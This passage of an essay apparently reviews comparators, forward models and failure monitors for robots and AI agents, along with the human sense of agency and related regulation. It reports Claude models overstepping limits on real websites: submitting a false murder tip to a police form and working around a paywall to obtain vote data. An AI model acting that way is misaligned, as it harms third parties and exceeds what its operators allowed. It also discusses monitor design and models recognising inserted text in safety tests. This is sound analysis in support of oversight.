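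This looks much like a comparator. Activity from before the output serves as the expected word, the word in the conversation is the observed one, and the model disowns the word if the two do not match. But the comparison covers only the model's own output. In the cup robot, the equivalent check would test whether the motors received the torques the inverse model chose, but would not detect that the gripper slipped. The model also gave its verdict in answer to a question, so the experiment does not show that a mismatch makes a model stop or correct itself during ordinary work.

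The model may not make a separate comparison. If it uses its earlier activity to judge which word would have fitted, the added pattern would also distort that judgment, even if the model had stored no intention. The study acknowledges a range of possibilities between recomputing the answer from the original text and reading off a stored intention.

In a related experiment in the same study, researchers told models that they might add a "thought" to the models' activity, and asked whether the models noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the added concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and the production models gave no false alarms in 100 runs where nothing was added. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts. They attribute the ability largely to post-training,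 the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) objects that the added activity may simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Runs without added activity cannot rule this out, because they lack the suspected cause of the bias. Correctly naming the concept is better evidence than answering "yes", and the objection applies less to the test with the replaced word because that test includes a comparison with random concepts.

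A model can also contain information about an error without using it. Aghzal and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was supposed to choose actions from a list on live websites. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were invented rather than taken from the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist. Given one invented action and one valid action, a probe that read the model's internal activity before it had written anything would give the invented one a higher error score about 80% of the time.

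Shifting the model's activity along the direction the probe had found corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. This amounts to about 28 actions repaired and about five broken out of every 100. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the benefit, so this kind of monitor would need retesting after every change to the agent's interface.

The ability to recognise inserted words also matters for safety research, which often inserts text into a model's earlier turns to see how it continues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues point out in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that such tests could become less valid if models recognise the insertion and act on it.

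### Actions that go as predicted but were not permitted

A comparator would not flag an action that had the expected result, even if the action was not allowed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

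In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in a police form with a false tip. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the model had predicted that the form would go through, its prediction error would have been zero. Its goal error would also have been zero, because it had performed an example task.

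Checking each call against the agent's permissions before it runs could prevent such errors, but only if the rules cover the case. The harness by Xu and colleagues can already block calls that break a task's rules. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A check that enforced only those instructions might well have let the tip through. Listing the actions an agent may take on outside websites would be safer than listing those it may not, though it would also block some harmless actions.

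In another case, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude obtained vote counts from the US state of Georgia by requesting an access token for a dashboard whose data is normally sold for a fee. Error correction may have been part of the problem. Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An agent that has typed an airport code into the wrong field should look for another way to enter it. If it treats a paywall as the same kind of obstacle, it will look for a way around the paywall too, and finding one will reduce its goal error to zero. The harness therefore has to mark a refusal differently from a failure, so that the agent stops and asks instead of trying again.

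## Whether a comparator lets an agent know what it has caused

An agent that checks its own work may also need to know which events it has caused. When the cup robot finds a cup broken on the floor, it has reason to change how it pushes only if its push broke the cup. Some roboticists have built comparators into robots to distinguish events the robot caused from other events, and describe the result as a step towards a sense of agency.

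In 2016, Guido Schillaci and colleagues had a robot learn to predict the noise of its own motors and dampen the sounds it predicted, so that other sounds stood out. In 2009, Alexandre Pitti and colleagues built a robot head that learned which visual changes went with its own movements, which the team took as a basic form of self-awareness. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues discuss both robots and argue that comparing predictions with observations cannot, by itself, give a robot a sense of agency.

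### What a match represents

Leaving aside what agency feels like, they ask what an agent would have to represent to count itself as the cause of an event. For an action a and an event e, it would need at least

mine(a) and cause(a, e)

A comparator that finds no prediction error provides only

equal(prediction, observation)

This equality contains no action, owner or cause. The comparator may just sort signals into two groups without even representing the equality, as a factory machine separates nuts from bolts by their shape without having a concept of either.

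Zaadnoordijk and colleagues then ask how Schillaci's robot could know that it had made a noise itself. They see three possibilities:

- The robot only sorts sounds by how well they match its predictions, and the researchers interpret the two groups as "self" and "other".
- The researchers have programmed the labels "self" and "other" into the robot, which attaches them to the two groups.
- The robot infers from the match that its own earlier action caused the sound, and that it is a distinct entity in the world.

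Programmed labels change little, because the robot would dampen the same sounds if the labels were "A" and "B". A robot that inferred that it had caused a sound could have a sense of agency, but that sense would come from the inference, and the match would serve only as evidence.

They concede that theorists may never have meant the match alone to be enough, but they object to how researchers use the theory. Experimenters who study adults can ignore the step of inferring from a match that one caused the outcome, because adults can already do this, but nobody can assume that a baby or a robot can.

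Even if what a signal represents depends on how an agent uses it, a match alone is not enough to represent "my action did this". If a robot repeats an action whenever it wants the result that followed last time, its match signal arguably does have that meaning, but only because of how the robot's planner uses it.

According to Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, a robot needs a model of its environment and of itself to infer from a match that it caused a change. It also has to put the match and the observed change into a form it can reason about, and be able to reason about causes. They expect this list to be incomplete.

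Research on babies suggests how an assessor might test for such an inference. When an experimenter ties a baby's limb to a mobile, the baby moves more. Simulations have shown that a simpler mechanism could produce this increase, so it does not prove that the baby has learned what moves the mobile. The baby's reaction when the connection ends is more informative. In a study of babies aged three to four and a half months, those whose brain activity showed a violated expectation when the connection ended also moved even more for a while, as if trying to restart the mobile. An assessor could likewise disconnect a robot's switch and observe how the robot responds, although a simple rule to retry failed actions would produce much the same behaviour.

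### The lamp and the dead switch

Suppose the robot presses a switch that does not work, and at the same moment a person across the room turns on the lamp with another switch. The robot predicted light and its camera detects light, so the prediction error is zero. Some variations show how matches and causes can come apart:

| What happens | Predicted | Observed | Match? | Did the robot light the lamp? |
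|---|---|---|---|---|
| The switch works | Light | Light | Yes | Yes |
| The switch is dead, but a person lights the lamp | Light | Light | Yes | No |
| The switch works, but the robot's model treats it as dead | Dark | Light | No | Yes |
| The switch is dead, and nobody else acts | Light | Dark | No | No |

A robot that treated a match between its prediction and its observation as the sign that it had caused an event would sometimes be wrong. If it predicted that a light would come on and a person turned the light on, it would conclude that it had done so itself. It would also conclude that it had not lit a lamp when it had, if it thought the switch it pressed was dead and so predicted no light.

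Adding a causal inference does not remove the risk of error. Suppose 95% of switches work, a working switch always lights the lamp, and there is a 2% chance that somebody else will light it in the same second. After one press followed by light, the probability that the robot's switch works is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 99.9%

The robot's conclusion would be reasonable but wrong, and most people in its place would make the same mistake. The robot could still meet every requirement that Zaadnoordijk and colleagues set, because their argument is about what an agent can represent, and an agent can represent a cause that was not there. A designer also needs the robot's causal beliefs to be true.

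The robot needs more evidence for that. It can turn the lamp off and press again, and if the room stays dark, the switch is dead. If light follows three presses in a row, coincidence is a very poor explanation, because with a dead switch that would happen only about eight times in a million. But the robot should press at random moments, because if it and the person both act when a clock strikes, their actions will keep coinciding.

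A helpful person might also watch the robot and light the lamp whenever it presses. The press would then be a cause of the light, and the comparison with doing nothing that Wilkins and Stathis propose would correctly show an effect. The robot would be wrong only about how the press caused the light.

### Robots that accumulate evidence

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, agree that a match is not enough on its own and propose a "double comparator". Their robot waves its arm and gathers evidence over time to decide whether the moving arm in its camera image is its own.

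A forward model predicts where the hand will appear, and a comparator measures the error e. A separate network estimates the probability p that the direction of movement in the image fits the commands to the joints. For a single measurement with a normal spread of σ, each new image changes the evidence that the arm is the robot's own by

−e²/(2σ²) + ln p + a constant

An error of one σ lowers the evidence by 0.5 and an error of three σ lowers it by 4.5, so the robot soon detects an imitator who is often slightly late. The robot also pauses for a random time of up to three seconds between waves, so another agent is unlikely to match its timing by chance.

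The researchers placed the robot at ten positions in front of a mirror and ran ten trials at each. At first it could not predict where the reflected hand would appear and did not recognise itself. After about ten seconds of learning, it recognised itself in all 100 trials. In another 100 trials it faced a robot of the same type that made the same movements with its own random pauses, and it never mistook that robot for itself. It also distinguished itself from a person who tried to copy it.

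These were easy scenes with only one moving object. Lanillos and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot would mistake a perfectly synchronised partner for itself, but add that people would also feel agency over an arm that always moved as they commanded. In the lamp example, the method should detect that the switch is dead after a few presses, but no amount of evidence could help if the person's timing stayed perfect.

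It is less clear that the double comparator answers the original argument. The researchers trained the second network on examples they had already sorted into self-generated and other movements, and they wrote the rule that turns a high score into "it is me". The robot's labels are therefore programmed, although it has much better evidence for applying them. This lets it tell its own arm from somebody else's, which may be all a robot in a busy workshop needs, but it would not let the robot work out that its arm broke a cup.

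### Adding goals and context

A comparator that checks only the latest movement also does not measure whether the agent's overall plan is working. Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, add goals and context by giving an agent two layers of control. The lower layer steers, compares each movement with the intended one, and keeps a running score of how well they match, the low-level sense of control. The upper layer chooses strategies and keeps its own slower score, which follows the lower one in steps of 0.1 every 50 milliseconds. When the upper score falls below a threshold, the agent picks a new strategy.

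Suppose both scores are 0.6, the threshold is 0.5, and a gust of wind reduces the lower score to 0.3. The upper score falls to 0.5 and then to 0.4, so the agent changes its strategy after 100 milliseconds. If the gust lasted only 50 milliseconds, the agent would keep its strategy and let the lower layer compensate.

Kahl and colleagues tested this in a simulated game in which a descending spaceship has to avoid obstacles while drifting sideways. They ran six game situations with the lower layer alone and with nine settings of the full system, for 60 runs in all. The agent crashed least often when it gave equal weight to its strategy and to feedback from its movements. A higher threshold led to more changes of strategy but not fewer crashes. With only one run per combination and some random drift, these differences could easily be due to chance.

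Their scores measure control but don't show who caused an event. If a gust pushed the ship exactly where the agent meant to steer, both scores would rise. Such a score could still be useful. A robot could report it to a human partner, or switch to a safer mode or ask for help when the score dropped. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, expect a robot's sense of agency to need several parts, including values that guide its choices and a way to distinguish its body from everything else. They treat predicting the results of one's actions as a prerequisite.

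### What people feel they have caused

The robots are based on a theory of how people sense their own agency, and recent experiments have cast doubt on it. If a sense of agency comes from a match between prediction and outcome, people should feel less responsible for a success that their movement could not have produced. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi et al., 2025) tested this theory against a simpler one, in which people compare the outcome directly with their goal and need no forward model.

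In each of two experiments, 16 people made quick pen movements on a graphics tablet to move an invisible cursor into a target. A cover hid their arms. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the experimenters sometimes swapped the colours. After some trials, people rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour.

The prediction theory implies high ratings whenever the colour was true, even if it was red. The goal theory implies high ratings whenever it was green. The table shows how strongly each factor affected the ratings in the researchers' statistical models, which tested one factor at a time:

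| Experiment | Distance of the misses from the target (pixels) | Effect of a green target | Effect of a true colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 40 | 10.4 | −1.9 |
| 2 | Up to 40 | 19.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 40 to 80 | 18.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 80 to 120 | 19.2 | 6.9 |

Goals clearly mattered much more than predictions, but it is harder to tell whether predictions played any part. The effect of a true colour seems to grow with the size of the miss, as it should if people could predict only large misses, but differences in the number of hits and misses in each comparison might also explain this. Schreiner and colleagues found no added effect of distance, but they tested whether ratings rose or fell with distance overall. The prediction theory implies that larger misses should raise ratings after red and lower them after green, and these effects could cancel out in such a test.

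People may also take credit for success and reject blame for failure, which would produce the same pattern. The experimenters acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They also did not ask people whether they had noticed their misses.

Older evidence suggests that the command plays some role. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which people found it much harder to recognise their own hand on a screen when somebody else moved their fingers. In an experiment by Atsushi Sato and Asako Yasuda, pressing the wrong key reduced the sense of agency, but so did hearing a tone the key did not usually produce. Schreiner and colleagues object that this experiment left out errors people had not noticed, which may be the cases where a wrong action had the intended result.

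Whichever theory is right, the human sense of agency is a poor model for a robot that must know what it has caused. People felt responsible for green targets they had missed. Other studies reviewed by Schreiner and colleagues found that people accept blame for typing errors that a computer has secretly inserted, and that they feel more in control when a computer blocks their wrong key presses, even though the blocking reduces their control. A robot with the same tendencies would wrongly identify itself as the cause when somebody else turned on the light.

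### From movement to thought

Frith applied his comparator theory of self-monitoring to thoughts as well as movements. Some people with schizophrenia report that somebody else has put thoughts into their minds, and he attributed this to a failed prediction too. Many philosophers and psychologists have since rejected the extension. Lukitsch (2025) defends it against their objections in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*.

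The most basic objection, from the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, is that predicting a thought already involves thinking it. Somebody who predicts the thought "I will take the tram" has just had that thought, so there is nothing left to compare. Lukitsch replies that a prediction need not be a complete copy of the thought, because people often have a vague sense of where a thought is going that becomes more precise as they think. On this view, the prediction turns into the thought, much as active inference treats a predicted sensation as the command for a movement.

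Gallagher also argues that a comparator for thoughts would be unnecessary. An arm can move because somebody else pushed it, but a person's thoughts are that person's own by default, and conscious attention can keep them on track. Lukitsch answers that the gradual sharpening of a prediction itself keeps a thought on track.

People experience a tune or a memory that comes to mind without warning as their own, although a simple comparator theory implies that such an unexpected thought should feel alien. Lukitsch suggests that a thought feels alien only when the prediction error persists, not when the mind soon resolves it. This could also explain why patients disown only certain thoughts, since the error might persist for some predictions and not for others.

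The replies make the theory more consistent but harder to test. If a prediction turns into the thought it predicts, a researcher needs a way to measure the two separately before an experiment could show a mismatch, and Lukitsch offers none. The dispute gives engineers little reason to add a comparator to an agent's reasoning merely so that the agent can recognise its thoughts as its own.

### How speakers catch their own errors

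Speech is a more testable case, because speakers often correct themselves mid-word. In an example from the psychologist Willem Levelt, someone describing a route says "to the ye- to the orange node". Researchers have three main explanations of how the speaker catches the error.

Levelt proposed that people monitor their speech by understanding it as they would somebody else's. They listen to what they say aloud and to an inner version they have prepared but not yet spoken. Nazbanou Nozari and colleagues proposed instead that speakers detect a conflict when two words, such as "yellow" and "orange", are active at once.

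Pickering and Garrod (2014), in *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models*, propose a comparator that checks what a speaker says against a prediction. The intention to speak starts the production of the words, and a copy of that intention goes to a forward model, which predicts their meaning, grammar and sound. In one example, the speaker predicts the opening vowel of "orange" but produces a "y". An inverse model adjusts the utterance if the difference is small, but the speaker has to start again if it is large.

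Pickering and Garrod's main argument against Levelt's inner listening is that it would be too slow. The sounds of a word are ready only about 145 milliseconds before the speaker says it, and understanding a word takes at least that long, which leaves no time to spot an error and stop. People also repair errors faster when they speak faster, which counts against the idea that speakers gain time by holding prepared words back, since repairs should then be slower in fast speech. In another experiment that Pickering and Garrod cite, researchers altered the sound of people's voices as they read words aloud, and the speakers began to compensate within about 100 milliseconds in some conditions.

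However, rapid compensation does not require a forward model. *Cerebellar and Cortical Correlates of Internal and External Speech Error Monitoring* (Runnqvist, Chanoine and colleagues, 2021) describes models in which the brain compares the sound of speech with a stored target. Pickering and Garrod's account also comes close to comparing speech with a goal. Their forward model receives the speaker's intention, so in Levelt's example it predicts the word the speaker meant to say. If it had received the word the speaker selected, it would have predicted "yellow" and the comparison would have shown no error.

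Runnqvist and colleagues looked for signs of all three mechanisms in the brains of 24 French speakers. They had the speakers read pairs of words silently and say some of the pairs aloud. Earlier pairs made the speakers more likely to swap the first sounds, for example by saying "tap coast" instead of "cap toast". People make such swaps more often when the result is two real words, so the researchers assumed that speakers monitor themselves more closely in those cases, even when they say the pair correctly.

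Activity in the right rear part of the cerebellum rose on correct answers with this higher risk. When people made errors, activity rose there and in areas that researchers associate with listening and with conflict. Runnqvist and colleagues conclude that speakers use forward models both while planning and while speaking. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the location of the activity doesn't show what the cells were computing.

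In *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs defends the listening account by proposing that the brain compares the word it selected for speaking with the word it recognises when listening. Critics point to patients who understand speech well but fail to notice their own errors, or the reverse. According to *Self-Monitoring in Speech Production*, Roelofs answers that the comparison can fail separately from comprehension. An eye-tracking study described in *Mind what you say* found no clear sign that people listen to their inner speech, although its method may not have been sensitive enough. Since Roelofs's version of the listening account also contains a comparator, the dispute is largely about which signals the comparator receives.

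Slips of the tongue show that a mismatch can reveal an error without disrupting the sense of agency. The speaker who says "ye-" produces something that does not match the prediction, yet has no doubt about who said it. A designer should likewise separate an artificial agent's judgement that an error occurred from its judgement about who caused it, so that a large prediction error makes the agent look for a cause but does not automatically clear it of responsibility.

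### Consciousness

An agent could correctly represent that it had lit a lamp without feeling anything, but some researchers treat a model of one's own effects as weak evidence of consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists 14 indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. One is that a system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. A forward model that receives the agent's commands and helps steer its movements would probably qualify, but one that only triggers an alarm is a less clear case. Butlin, Long and colleagues do not treat any single indicator as proof, and they assume for the sake of argument that the right computations would be enough for consciousness. Others deny this, and Prescott and colleagues note that some researchers think only living things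 can have subjective experience. Adding a forward model to a cup robot is therefore very little reason to think the robot conscious. If a system already has many of the other indicators, adding a forward model would be a reason to reassess the whole design before building in more indicators.

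## Testing the design against simpler monitors before requiring it

A forward model needs data, computing time and upkeep, so a designer should check that it catches failures a simpler monitor would miss. Several research groups published such comparisons in 2026, but none covers every simple alternative.

### Monitors that do not predict outcomes

Instead of using a monitor to decide when to replan, a robot can simply call its policy more often. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on three sets of simulated LIBERO tasks. One robot called its policy every 8 actions and another every 64. A third planned 64 actions at a time, while a small network proposed its own action from the latest image. If the proposal differed too much from the plan, the robot dropped the rest of the plan and called the policy again.

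| Robot | Success (%) | Policy calls per task | Computing time per task (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan every 8 actions | 96.0 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| New plan every 64 actions | 79.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| New plan after 64 actions or a failed check | 90.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

The check recovered most of the lost success, and it needs no forward model because the small network predicts an action rather than an outcome. But replanning at a fixed interval, which Wang and colleagues did not test, might have done as well. At about 116 actions per task, a robot that replanned every 16 actions would make seven or eight policy calls and take roughly 8 to 10 seconds.

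A monitor can also check whether successive plans agree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a 2024 system that works this way. The robot's policy plans a chunk of actions, carries out part of it and plans again, so the old and new plans overlap. Sentinel measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences over the run. The total is high for a robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but low for one that consistently plans to put a cup in the wrong place. To catch the second kind of failure, Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Together the two parts detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks.

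The agreement check alone did less well in later tests. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested it in *REAP* on three newer policies in simulation, where its balanced accuracy was 51% to 58%, barely above chance. The check also needed many sampled plans at each step, which raised the time per policy call from 67 to 224 milliseconds.

Other monitors check the policy's internal activity for warning signs. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to give each step a failure score. The training data record only whether each run succeeded, so the network has to learn which steps signal failure. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. On LIBERO tasks, the network's balanced accuracy was 83% to 89%. It took about a millisecond per step, while a vision-language model that watched one policy's runs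 took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate (71% compared with 84%).

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used internal activity to track progress instead. They fitted a linear formula that estimates how much of the task remains, using only successful runs. The alarm score at time t is

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If the cup robot usually takes 10 seconds, and after 5 seconds the formula estimates that 80% of the task remains, the score is 0.3. The calculation takes 0.026 milliseconds. With false alarms held to 5%, it caught 19% of simulated failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. It should be better at detecting a stalled robot than a sudden accident in a run that is on schedule.

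Fixed rules on permitted actions need no training. A rule might cap the arm's speed or keep the gripper inside a marked area. Such a rule would not detect a slipping cup, but unlike a comparator, it could block a forbidden action that was going as predicted.

### What prediction adds in ReAP

ReAP combines a simple monitor with a forward model, so we can see what the forward model contributes. The simple monitor is an image check, trained on successful and failed runs, that estimates how likely the run is to fail from the current camera images. The forward model uses the same image features and the robot's next actions to predict the features that will follow, and the image check scores those too. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

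Liu and colleagues rate monitors on both accuracy and speed. For each failed run, a monitor scores the fraction of the run remaining when it raises the alarm, or zero if it never does. The final score is the mean of the average failed-run score and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. A monitor that raised the alarm halfway through every failed run and gave false alarms in 10% of successful runs would score (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70.

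| Policy and benchmark | Best competing monitor | ReAP, image check only | ReAP, prediction only | ReAP, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 |

The full system had the best score in all four settings, but with OpenVLA, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, most of its lead over competing monitors came from the image check. Prediction added 0.01 to 0.03. On balanced accuracy, which ignores speed, a competing monitor did better in three of the four settings. On a real robot, with 40 test runs per task, ReAP led at stacking plates and picking up cubes, but at folding cloth it came second to SAFE, a classifier that reads the policy's internal features.

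ReAP has a forward model but no comparator for prediction errors, since it never checks its predicted features against the actual features that follow. Its results are therefore evidence about predicting risk. *CheckVLA* provides better evidence about detecting mismatches, and its detector clearly beat the best simpler monitor.

### An acceptance test

An acceptance test should run the full design and simpler alternatives on the same tasks, first with equal computing budgets. ReAP's forward model adds 14 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy call, or about 21%. A fair alternative would use that time to call the policy more often or to run an additional, separately trained image check. If the alternative does as well, the gain came from the extra computing time rather than from prediction. The ReAP tests don't include this comparison.

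Next, as a control, the designer retrains the forward model without the commands. If detection stays the same, the monitor is only recognising bad situations. In ReAP's test with OpenVLA, leaving out the commands cut the forward model's score from 0.683 to at most 0.541. But the model was predicting only one step ahead, so the control could have come close to the image check's 0.671 by predicting no change. Its low score suggests that it was a poor control. The difference between 0.683 and 0.671 is probably a better guide to how much the commands improve detection.

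A shuffled-action control gives the same trained model commands from another run of the same task. If detection hardly changes, the model does not use its commands. ReAP's score fell to 0.618 and the error in its predicted features rose by about 7%, so its model uses them. The fall may overstate how much the correct commands help, because wrong commands can also introduce errors.

The assessor should then hold out whole types of failure, such as slips or blocked cameras, from the monitor's training. A large drop in detection would show that the monitor had learned particular failures and would miss others. Most researchers hold out tasks instead, which is a weaker test because a robot can drop a new object in the same way as a familiar one. Even on this weaker test, ReAP's lead almost disappeared. On three unfamiliar tasks, it scored 0.568 and the best competitor 0.556, a difference much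 smaller than the variation between training runs. Progress probes have an advantage with unfamiliar failures because they learn only from successes, so every failure is new to them. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, they gave a random failed run a higher alarm score than a random successful one 90% of the time, compared with 91% on familiar tasks.

Assessors need to count false alarms per episode, and combining two alarms raises the count. In one set of OpenVLA runs with a false-alarm target of 15%, ReAP's image check gave false alarms in 14 of 75 successful runs, and the full system gave them in 21. The full system also caught 62 of 75 failures, while the image check caught 45. To find out whether the forward model accounted for the 17 extra catches, an assessor would lower the image check's threshold until it also gave false alarms in 21 runs, then recount the failures it caught. If it then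 caught 62, the forward model would have added nothing.

Tests should measure an alarm's delay from the moment something goes wrong. With OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came an average of about 43 steps, or 8% of the run, before that moment, based on a vision-language model's estimates of when failures occurred. The forward model predicted only one step ahead, so it cannot have simulated the failure. The monitor must instead have detected situations that tend to end in failure. With π0, predicting 1, 10 or 30 steps ahead gave nearly the same scores (0.745, 0.755 and 0.736).

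Early alarms can also be indiscriminate. One competing monitor flagged about 59 of π0's 60 failures, on average well before they began, but its balanced accuracy was only 53% because it also flagged most of the successes. This part of the test should also include the clock without sensors from *EgoOddball*, because a monitor that cannot beat it has not been shown to detect anything.

The last measure is task success after the alarm has changed what the robot does. If a monitor detects failures well but success does not rise, the repair is the weak point. ReAP's alarms did not change the robot's actions in its real-robot trials, so its effect on success is unknown. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, connected their monitor to recovery routines. In 40 real trials of packing reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them and completed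 35 tasks. The monitor triggered no false recoveries in these trials or in 40 simulated ones, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% per trial. No trials were run without the monitor, so the gain in success is unclear. RoboMonitor used a forward model only in training, to learn useful image features. During operation, the monitor needs only the instruction and the camera images.

Acting on predictions can also make an agent perform worse. In *Describe-Then-Act*, Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the outcome of a planned chunk of actions from the policy's internal state, and to reject bad plans. On a set of 90 tasks, moderate rejection raised success by 1.7%, mostly on the tasks that were hardest for the robot. Stricter rejection lowered success by 4.4% because it rejected too many good plans.

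### Whether the monitor should share the policy's features

A monitor that reads the policy's internal features may miss the same failures as the policy. If those features do not change when coffee beans spill, the monitor cannot detect the spill. This may be why the progress probe did badly when a real robot poured beans into a bowl. It gave a random moment after a failure a higher alarm score than a random normal moment only 26% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the figure was 84% when Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on other tasks and tested it on this one. They had only 20 runs of the task, so neither figure is reliable.

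There is also good evidence that policy features help. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to π0.5 and to PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on. In simulation, the probe on π0.5 ranked a failed run above a successful one 93% of the time, and the probe on PaliGemma did so 88% of the time. Robometer, a model trained on many videos of robots succeeding and failing, scored 61%, or 81% after further training on the same tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that learning to act gives a network features that matter for success. The policy-aligned verifier also worked better with the policy's features than with general image features.

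In ReAP's results with OpenVLA, however, a simple classifier on general-purpose image features scored 0.635, slightly more than SAFE's 0.622 with OpenVLA's own features. An external monitor can also work on a policy it was not trained on. After training on OpenVLA's runs, ReAP scored 0.746 when it monitored π0, not far below the 0.780 it reached after training on π0's own runs. By contrast, Pappa and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor must be retrained for each policy architecture.

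These comparisons measure accuracy, but even an accurate second monitor adds little if it misses the same failures as the first. In the OpenVLA runs above, ReAP's forward model missed 17 of the 75 failures and its image check missed 30. If the misses had been independent, both monitors would have missed about 7 of the same failures, but they shared 13. With π0, both missed 9 of 60 failures, compared with about 4 expected under independence. The two monitors use the same image features, which could explain the overlap, although some failures may be hard for any monitor to detect.

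An assessor can make the same calculation for a monitor inside the policy and one outside it. The more often both miss the same failures, the weaker the case for using both. All the learned monitors described here depend on the robot's cameras, directly or through the policy, so a dirty lens could make them all miss a failure. A force sensor in the gripper would be more independent of these monitors than another network that uses the same images.

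### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act (2024) does not mention forward models or comparators in its articles on robustness and human oversight. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and allows developers to achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems, which includes "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and stopping the system safely. A comparator could help a developer meet both articles, but so could a progress probe. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, but does not set a detection rate. These articles do not cover the many robots and software agents that are not high-risk under the Act.

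The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) comes closer to a fixed rule on permitted actions. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space. Here too, the manufacturer decides how to meet the requirement.

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, lists a comparator among its techniques for detecting hardware faults. That comparator checks the outputs of separate processors against each other. It would detect a broken chip but not a slipping cup, because both processors would correctly compute the same command.

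Some robot standards have required both a particular structure and a level of reliability. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, on industrial robots, required by default that safety controls fail dangerously less than once in a million hours and be structured so that no single fault disables the safety function. This is a precedent for regulating design, though not for requiring an agent to predict the results of its actions.

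### Requiring a design or requiring a result

The best argument for requiring a design is that testing cannot cover rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has an undetected harmful failure less than once in 10,000 tasks, an assessor would need about 30,000 tasks without one. Inspecting the software takes far less time and can establish that the robot predicts each outcome, compares it with the result and keeps a record. The record would also help investigators after an accident, such as a cup falling off a table. If the robot had predicted that the cup would stay on the table, they would look for a bad prediction or an outside cause. If it had predicted the fall, they would ask why it acted anyway.

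However, a developer could satisfy such a rule with a comparator whose threshold is so high that it never raises an alarm. The rule would also need a strict definition of a forward model, because under the theorems that seem to make models necessary, something as simple as a fixed response counts as a model. And it would exclude monitors that work, such as ReAP, which has no comparator for prediction errors, and a progress probe, which has no forward model either.

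Requiring a tested level of error detection avoids these problems, because the developer can use any design that passes. But a detection rate on its own is the wrong requirement, because it ignores how often the robot fails. A robot that fails in 20% of tasks and detects 90% of its failures leaves 20 undetected per 1,000 tasks, while one that fails in 1% and detects none leaves 10. A regulator should therefore limit undetected harmful failures per task. It should also limit false alarms, which could otherwise lead operators to switch the monitor off.

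Developers who know which failures the test includes can train on them, so the assessor should keep some types of failure secret. The assessor should also repeat the test after each change to the policy, because a monitor that was accurate with the old policy may be less accurate with the new one.

Present evidence favors requiring a tested level of performance over requiring a forward model. In ReAP, adding a forward model to a good image check improved it only slightly, and the larger advantage in *CheckVLA* was measured in simulation. For failures too rare to test, a regulator could add narrower design rules that an inspector can check, such as a complete log of commands and observations and a stop control that works even if the policy fails.
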